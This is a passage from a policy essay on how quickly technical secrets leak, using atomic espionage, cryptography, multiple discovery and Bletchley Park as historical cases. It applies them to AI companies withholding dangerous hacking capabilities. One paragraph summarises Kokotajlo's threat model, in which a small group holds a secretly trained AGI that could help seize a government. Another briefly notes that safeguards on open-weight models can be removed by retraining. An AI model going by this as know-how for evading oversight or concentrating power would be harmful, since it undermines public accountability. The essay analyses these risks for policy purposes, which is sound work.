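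The task force's estimate is much less accurate for cryptography. The task force reported in July 1970, six months after James Ellis proved that public-key cryptography was possible. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies is known to have had the idea until nearly five years after his proof, and differential cryptanalysis stayed secret almost three times as long. The recent cases in software and biology are a poor test of the estimate, because the people withholding the findings usually planned to publish them within months or a few years.

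Ord makes a narrower estimate, that key ideas would leak from a project as secure as Los Alamos roughly two months to two years after the breakthrough. The time it took for the British finding that a uranium bomb was feasible to leak matches the lower figure, and the time for implosion falls within the range. The plutonium route took the Soviets 2 years and 10 months counting from Louis Turner's paper, which is outside the range, or a little over two years counting from the discovery of plutonium in the winter of 1940–41.

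Ord concedes that the Soviet successes may have depended on unusual conditions, including a large spy network and many Communist sympathisers in Western universities, but still expects spying to remain very effective for those who choose to use it. The range is a reasonable warning to anyone whose rival is a determined government, but not an estimate of how long a secret normally lasts.

### How often do people make the same discovery?

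Alexander Graham Bell applied for a telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such inventions, which several people had made independently at about the same time, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable*. They argued that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place. The technology writer Brian Potter recently reviewed the history and concluded that multiple invention was "extremely common", as (Roughly) Daily's *Great minds think alike* (2025) reports. In his view, many people see the same uses for a new possibility such as electricity, and important problems attract many inventors who have the same materials to work with.

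The sociologist Robert Merton proposed that all scientific discoveries are, in principle, made independently by more than one person, according to *Classics in Historiography of Science*. One of his examples, the eighteenth-century English scientist Henry Cavendish, comes close to an experiment in withholding. Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished, and other people made them again. He found the law of force between electric charges about 12 years before Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published it, and anticipated Ohm's law by about 46 years.

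A list of repeated discoveries can't show how often discoveries repeat, because it leaves out those that only one person made. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, warned that "inevitability" holds only under conditions that nobody had properly identified. Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed. Merton argued that if funders cut the number of people working on a problem, its solution may stop being inevitable, at least for a while.

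Researchers who count all the work in a field find much lower rates of independent discovery. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery* reviews several such studies. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said that somebody had beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 percent. In structural biology, where laboratories register their results before publishing, two teams had independently worked on the same protein in 2.9 percent of cases.

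If an idea has a 2 to 3 percent chance each year of being published by somebody else, the chance that nobody else publishes it within 20 years is 54 to 67 percent (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). At that rate, most ordinary ideas would stay unpublished for two decades if their first discoverer said nothing. But important ideas attract more people. In one study, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea has a 10 percent chance of rediscovery each year, the chance that it goes 20 years without being rediscovered is only 12 percent.

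People usually withhold a finding because they can see that it matters, so the higher rate is the better guide. At that rate, 10 percent a year, half of the findings would still be undiscovered after six and a half years, yet outsiders repeated 12 of the findings in the table within about a year. The difference is partly real, because many of these findings were a short step from published work, and partly a selection effect, since many of the cases are famous because somebody else found the same thing.

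Even a large, capable research community can miss something for decades, as happened in mathematics during the Cold War. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, was stuck on one problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When the Iron Curtain fell, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. American mathematicians had missed the answer without anyone needing to classify it, because the two communities had drifted towards different questions.

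### Do secrets fail when too many people know?

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) presents a formula meant to estimate how quickly a secret fails as more people share it. The paper is about conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, but the formula could apply to any secret.

If each of *N* insiders has a chance *p* of exposing the secret in a given year, on purpose or by accident, the chance that at least one does so that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes treated this as a constant yearly rate of exposure, so the chance that the secret is out after *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*)). With Grimes's lowest value of *p*, about four in a million, a secret known to 1,000 people has a 4 percent chance of exposure over ten years, and one known to 10,000 has a 33 percent chance.

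Grimes estimated the leak rate, *p*, from three scandals: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, misleading forensic evidence from the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each scandal broke. At the lowest estimated leak rate, the chance of exposure stays below 5 percent only if no more than about 2,500 people know a secret kept for five years, 1,257 for ten years or 125 for a century.

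These limits look more precise than they are. Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA employees as insiders to make conspirators look as good as possible at keeping secrets. Robbins (2017) objects in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that the true number could have been hundreds or even tens. If it was 300, the leak rate was a hundred times higher, and the five-year limit falls from about 2,500 people to 25. Grimes's estimate of the leak rate from the FBI case was already 60 times higher than his estimate from PRISM.

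The formula also caps the average rate of exposure at one a year, however many people know the secret, so a secret shared with everyone on Earth would still have a 5 percent chance of lasting three years. A separate error made the calculated chance that a secret was already out fall as the people who knew it died. Grimes (2016) fixed that error in *Correction*. It had not affected the main conclusions.

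Hagen's more basic objection, in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail* (2022), is that Grimes used only secrets that came out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't. Grimes acknowledged that this might make the leak rate too high, but thought the high estimates of staff numbers more than made up for it. Hagen also disputes the assumption that one leak is enough to expose a secret. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the phone company AT&T, reported that it was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and two NSA employees raised similar concerns. Little changed until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013.

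People have less reason to blow the whistle on a scientific secret than on a scandal if they think the secrecy protects their country. But a spy only has to convince one foreign government, which can test a technical claim for itself, and the public may never hear of it. The Manhattan Project, with its 500,000 workers, stayed out of public view until Hiroshima, but by then Soviet intelligence had been reading its secrets for more than two years. Grimes's model covers public exposure, so it is little help in estimating how soon a rival learns a secret.

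### A secret that thousands of people kept

Britain's wartime codebreaking shows how well a large organisation can keep a secret. By early 1945 about 9,000 people worked for Bletchley Park, the centre that read German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine. The Germans suspected leaks several times but kept using Enigma until they surrendered. The British public learned the story only in 1974, when Frederick Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, published *The Ultra Secret*. Books in Poland and France had revealed parts of it a few years earlier.

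Most of the staff at Bletchley Park knew only their own part of the work. The British also gave the Germans other explanations for British successes. For example, before attacking a supply convoy they had found by reading Enigma messages, they would often send a plane over it so that the convoy's crew would blame the plane. The British could therefore use the secret for years without giving it away, which was impossible with the atomic bomb.

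In Grimes's model, 9,000 people would have had about a one-in-three chance of keeping a secret like Bletchley Park's from 1945 to 1974 at the lowest leak rate, and almost no chance at the rate from the FBI case. Whether Bletchley Park's success looks unremarkable or extraordinary therefore depends on which scandal the leak rate comes from.

John Cairncross, who had already given the Soviet Union the British bomb findings, went to work at Bletchley Park in 1942 and passed important decrypts to the Soviets. Britain first broke wartime Enigma messages in January 1940, so it kept the secret from the Soviet Union for about three years at most, from Germany for more than five, and from the British public for 34, until 1974.

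### Secrets that nobody has counted

The table includes only secrets that have come out, so it is biased toward short ones, especially in recent decades. Suppose governments created 100 secrets in 1980, of which half would last five years and half would last sixty. A historian in 2026 would know about only the five-year secrets and might conclude that all secrets last five years. None of the table's secrets from after 2000 stayed out of public view for much more than two years, but any that are still intact would be missing from it.

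Deliberate releases also ended some secrets early. The botulinum sequence, for example, might otherwise have stayed secret for many years. The famous cases tend to involve problems that several capable groups were already working on, such as fission in 1939 or reasoning models in 2024. An obscure finding that nobody else was looking for would probably stay secret much longer, and its discoverers might never mention it.

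These biases make secrecy look shorter-lived than it is. Undetected spying makes it look longer-lived, and some of the "unknown" entries in the table may be secrets that got out early.

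## What does the record imply for withholding dangerous AI capabilities?

To match a restricted AI model, a rival needs the ideas behind it, a lot of computing power, and either a copy of the weights or the skill to train new ones. Governments and scientists have tried to control something like each of these before, so those cases give some idea of how long each might stay out of reach.

### Where the comparison holds

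Like a discovery about ciphers, an algorithmic idea fits in a short paper, and other competent people can rediscover it. GCHQ kept its discoveries about public-key cryptography to itself for three to six years and did nothing noticeable with them. An AI company probably couldn't keep an idea secret that long, because it sells what its ideas produce, so competitors soon know that something works. Many more people also look for new ideas in AI today than worked on ciphers in the 1970s. However, a new training method, unlike a cipher method, may be useless without thousands of expensive chips.

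Model weights are more like enriched uranium, because a rival has to steal them or make an equivalent. But a thief can run as many copies of a model as the available computers allow, while a bomb uses up its uranium. Weights also lose their value much faster. Stolen uranium would still work decades later, but a free model with similar hacking skills appeared less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Even perfect security around the weights could not have kept that ability exclusive any longer.

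Computing power is the closest thing AI has to the plants that make bomb material. Training the best models can take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which are expensive and hard to hide. But the policy researcher Helen Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that this obstacle shrinks with time. The best model costs more to train each year, but reaching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. If the cost fell to a third each year, for example, a capability that first cost $100 million would cost about $1.2 million four years later. Toner imagines a world in which bombs need less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch everyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium.

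Enrichment did become much cheaper when centrifuges replaced older methods, so the contrast with AI is slightly overstated. But every bomb still needs a minimum amount of material, and nobody has found a similar limit for AI. Controls on chips may therefore reduce the number of groups that can build the best models, but they can't keep the hacking abilities of last year's models from criminals for long. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan likewise argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, so governments that tried to stop its spread would need increasingly intrusive controls. Inspection would also be difficult, because, as the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* notes, once a model runs on a user's own hardware, nobody else can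 detect misuse or enforce safeguards.

The older cases are least useful for predicting what happens when AI systems do the research. Suppose AI gave a field the equivalent of ten times as many researchers. If a finding had a 10 percent chance of being rediscovered each year, that chance would rise to about 65 percent, and the secret's half-life would fall from six and a half years to eight months. This assumes that the extra researchers search independently, but a thousand copies of one model may all overlook the same thing. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI found their cryptographic weaknesses separately, so a finding like IBM's attack on ciphers would probably not stay secret for 16 years now.

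### When does publishing help defenders?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, worked out when publishing a result helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers gain only if they can use the result but could not have found it themselves, a range of ability known in the paper as the "Goldilocks zone". A government laboratory may be above this range and an ordinary criminal below it. The range also depends on what a company publishes. A new insight mostly helps other experts, computer code helps people with less skill, and weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

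Disclosing a danger helps defenders if they didn't already know about it, if a good defence exists, and if they can install it widely. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to everyone over the internet. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. Publishing a centrifuge design would help a country make a bomb without helping its neighbours protect themselves.

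Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would help attackers more often in AI than in software security. Many misuses of AI exploit ordinary habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone, which can't be patched. This seems right for fake voices and text, which were major worries in 2020. But the ability Anthropic withheld in 2026 was hacking, and defenders can often fix the flaws a hacking model finds. AI that helps people make pathogens is a much harder case, because there may be no vaccine or treatment.

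They also rejected the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They wanted researchers to ask what the whole field should do, because if every laboratory used this excuse, every laboratory would publish. This is a good rule where other laboratories might follow it, but a company can't give defenders more time by withholding something that others have already released.

### The case for withholding

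Bostrom writes that people commonly presume in favour of spreading knowledge, and warns that they easily overlook the dangers of information because these are subtler than physical threats. *Types of information hazards*, a summary of Bostrom's scheme, includes the *attention hazard*, in which drawing attention to a powerful idea raises the risk even if the idea is already known.

A company that withholds a model can still release it later, but it can't take back a release. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues) argues that this should favour caution when the consequences are very uncertain. The argument is strongest for releases of model weights, because users can cheaply retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards and developers struggle to enforce their licences, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025).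 Withholding isn't completely reversible either, since defenders can't recover the months they spent without the model.

Even a few months' head start can be useful. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* reported that the latest release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks had more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. This is the kind of work a head start is supposed to allow, though Anthropic was reporting on its own programme, and a count of patches doesn't show how many attacks they prevented.

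But other companies can easily undo one company's restraint. If seven companies have the same dangerous model, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to release, the chance that at least one releases it is about 52 percent. Wasil and colleagues cite this problem, the *unilateralist's curse*, to argue against sharing research indiscriminately, because sharing helps the least careful developers catch up. Once several companies have caught up, though, one company's caution provides little protection.

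### What secrecy costs

Arvin Quist's chapter *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* gives examples of mistakes that secrecy caused or kept from being corrected. In 1912 and 1913 the British navy was so secretive about choosing a system for aiming its ships' guns that it picked an inferior one, and it suffered heavily for this at the Battle of Jutland. In the 1960 presidential election, John F. Kennedy claimed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. American spy flights had shown otherwise, but Richard Nixon couldn't say so, and he narrowly lost.

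Secrecy also kept American officials from correcting each other. *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards* describes how Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, planned to use nearly all its weapons in a first strike. It could easily dismiss objections from RAND Corporation analysts because they had not seen its intelligence. President Eisenhower learned that the plans were excessive, but did not commission a study of the lasting environmental damage.

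Quist counts the withheld carbon figure as a success and does not think secrecy always backfires. A committee that advised in 1945 on declassifying the Manhattan Project's science thought the value of secrecy depended on how soon a war might come. It judged that close control made sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but would weaken the United States "disastrously" perhaps twenty years later. The benefits of secrecy come first, and the harm builds up over time. For AI companies, whose leads last months, the benefits may also end very soon.

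Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, applies the argument about mistakes to AI in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI at least as good as the best humans at every mental task. He guesses that companies typically have a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it, and he expects them to hide AGI for longer while they use it to build something more powerful. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the system could be trusted, with hardly anyone outside to correct them. Even if they judged correctly, an equally small group would control a system that could help them take over a government.

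Kokotajlo points out that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The project also shut out useful advice. President Roosevelt gave nuclear policy to a small political committee, and Vannevar Bush told the scientists not to consider or suggest policy. Ord calls this a large mistake, because scientists did much of the most insightful thinking about atomic weapons.

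Secrecy also slows any defender who isn't on the list of approved users. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that attackers might use the best AI against a country whose defenders can't get it because of high prices or another state's export rules. Even approved users can lose access if the supplier or its government changes its mind.

### Would telling a few outsiders be enough?

Supporters of secrecy can reply that outsiders can criticise a finding without publishing it. *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards* recommends testing ideas inside secure communities and clearly defining what must stay secret. The UK's AI Security Institute already does something similar when it tests models before release.

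Kokotajlo goes further, proposing that companies publish what their best internal models can do, along with a written case for why those models are safe. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access, but the weights would stay private. He thinks this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. He accepts that hostile groups would learn some things sooner, but expects the Chinese government to know most of them anyway.

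Selective disclosure protects better against mistakes than against the concentration of power. Outside researchers may find a flaw that the developers missed, but they can't make a company act on it unless the law gives somebody that authority. Kokotajlo admits that the same small group would still make the decisions. More people would at least be able to object in time.

### Can safety work wait?

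Ord thinks the atomic bomb shows why developers can't wait until just before AI reaches general intelligence to work out how to control it, as some people have suggested. If ideas leaked within two months to two years, as Ord estimates, rivals would be close behind and the leader would have almost no time to spend on safety. Developers would therefore have to do safety research while making AI more powerful.

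Turning a leaked idea into a capability takes time, however. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb almost eight years after its spies obtained Britain's findings. Leading AI companies already have most of the equipment they need, so they can use a new idea much sooner. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. Adding Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months before an announcement gives a total of roughly seven to thirteen months. A rival company may need much less time, and a leader's lead shrinks while it stops to work on safety.

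Ord's conclusion holds even if the lead is at the longer end of that range. Nobody knows how long the safety work will take, so a developer can't count on finishing it in seven months or even thirteen. Some of the work may be impossible to finish without the most advanced model, which is a reason to start the rest early.

### Six months to repair

Suppose a company gives defenders a new hacking model in January, and attackers get an equivalent in July. If defenders need four months to fix the flaws it finds, they finish in May with two months to spare. If they need ten months, they finish in November, which gives attackers four months to exploit the flaws that remain.

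If attackers could do irreparable damage in their first week, withholding the capability for six months would help only if the repairs took less than six months; otherwise it would just postpone the damage. If the harm builds up gradually, as with fraud, withholding helps even if the repairs take longer, because a public release in January would have left defenders exposed for all ten months. The table shows how long attackers could use the capability before the repairs were finished.

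| Lag before attackers have it | 1-month repair | 4-month repair | 10-month repair | 3-year repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | 3 months | 9 months | 35 months |
| 4 months | None | None | 6 months | 32 months |
| 6 months | None | None | 4 months | 30 months |
| 12 months | None | None | None | 24 months |

Withholding makes the most difference when the repair takes about as long as the lag. The extra time hardly matters for a one-month repair, and a three-year repair, such as replacing a country's cryptography, will be far from finished whatever the company does. For repairs in between, a small difference in the lag can determine whether defenders finish in time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind proprietary models and Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind. Defenders who needed four months would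 finish about a month too late with a 93-day lag and almost two months early with a 177-day lag.

Defenders don't fix every vulnerable system at once. If they fix half of the remaining systems every two months, a quarter are still vulnerable after four months and an eighth after six. Some are never fixed. Extra time therefore reduces the number of easy targets but doesn't eliminate them.

Secrecy can also slow repairs, so withholding a capability helps only if it delays attackers by more than it slows defenders. Suppose repairs would take six months if everyone worked on them in public, but ten if only a few approved partners did. If withholding delays attackers by six months, it cuts the exposure from six months to four. If the partners needed fourteen months, the exposure would rise to eight, and publishing at once would have been better.

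A company that says it is withholding a capability to gain time should therefore be able to say who benefits from the delay. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) proposes that reviewers name the groups a restriction affects and list the other ways each group could get the capability. Reviewers would also state which protections defenders can install, and when, so that outsiders could later check whether the restriction had worked.

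Toner calls the period before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer" and suggests lengthening it by delaying the spread a little or by forecasting the danger sooner, so that defenders can start before the model exists. In the ten-month example, three months' warning would cut the exposure from four months to one without any additional secrecy. Many defences also don't require advance access to a model. Governments can stockpile protective equipment, improve disease monitoring and screen DNA orders, and these measures help regardless of who the attacker is. But Toner doubts that such buffers will be enough if AI advances very quickly and several new dangers arrive at once.

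### The options in late 2026

Saying nothing gives a company the longest lead, since OpenAI and Google each had most of their lead before they announced anything. But outsiders can't prepare for a danger they don't know about. Silence makes most sense for a short time, while a company warns the people who can fix the problem, or for a finding that no defence could counter. Wasil and colleagues suggest storing withheld findings in private, time-stamped repositories so researchers could later prove who was first. Gregory Breit also had to address researchers' worries about credit in 1940.

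Announcing a result without the details warns defenders but also attracts imitators, a complaint Craig Gidney made about Google's quantum attack. Ord notes that after Hiroshima, governments knew they could build a bomb if they spent enough. AI companies are already spending heavily, so they probably learn less from a general announcement. Kokotajlo used to think that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but he now expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway. A specific hint, such as OpenAI's remark that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, is more useful to rivals.

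A restricted release lets chosen defenders use the model immediately. This works best when a few companies can repair software for everybody else. Kapoor and Narayanan worry about schools, hospitals and power grids, which are often poorly defended and may have nobody to install the repairs. A restriction can also be loosened in stages. In June 2026, two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic opened a model of the same kind to the public with safeguards, according to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). The company still controlled the weights, so it could tighten the safeguards later. But Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without such safeguards.

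Özcan and colleagues propose tiered open release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights only after showing that the risks are manageable, and otherwise shares it more narrowly. This would keep the benefits of open weights for most models, including for researchers and for countries that don't want to depend on a foreign supplier. But developers have no common standard for deciding which models are safe to publish, so one company can release a model that another would consider too dangerous. Tiered release also can't protect against a developer that ignores it.

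An agreed pause could delay a new capability everywhere at once. The biologists' pause of 1974 lasted seven months and involved few laboratories, while AI companies have billions of dollars at stake and their governments want to stay ahead. Forecasters expected Anthropic's training delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days, which supports Kokotajlo's view that a serious slowdown needs international coordination. Large clusters of chips are easier to track than ideas. Toner thinks features built into chips might one day help the United States and China each check that the other is keeping an agreement, but says the technology still needs a lot of work.
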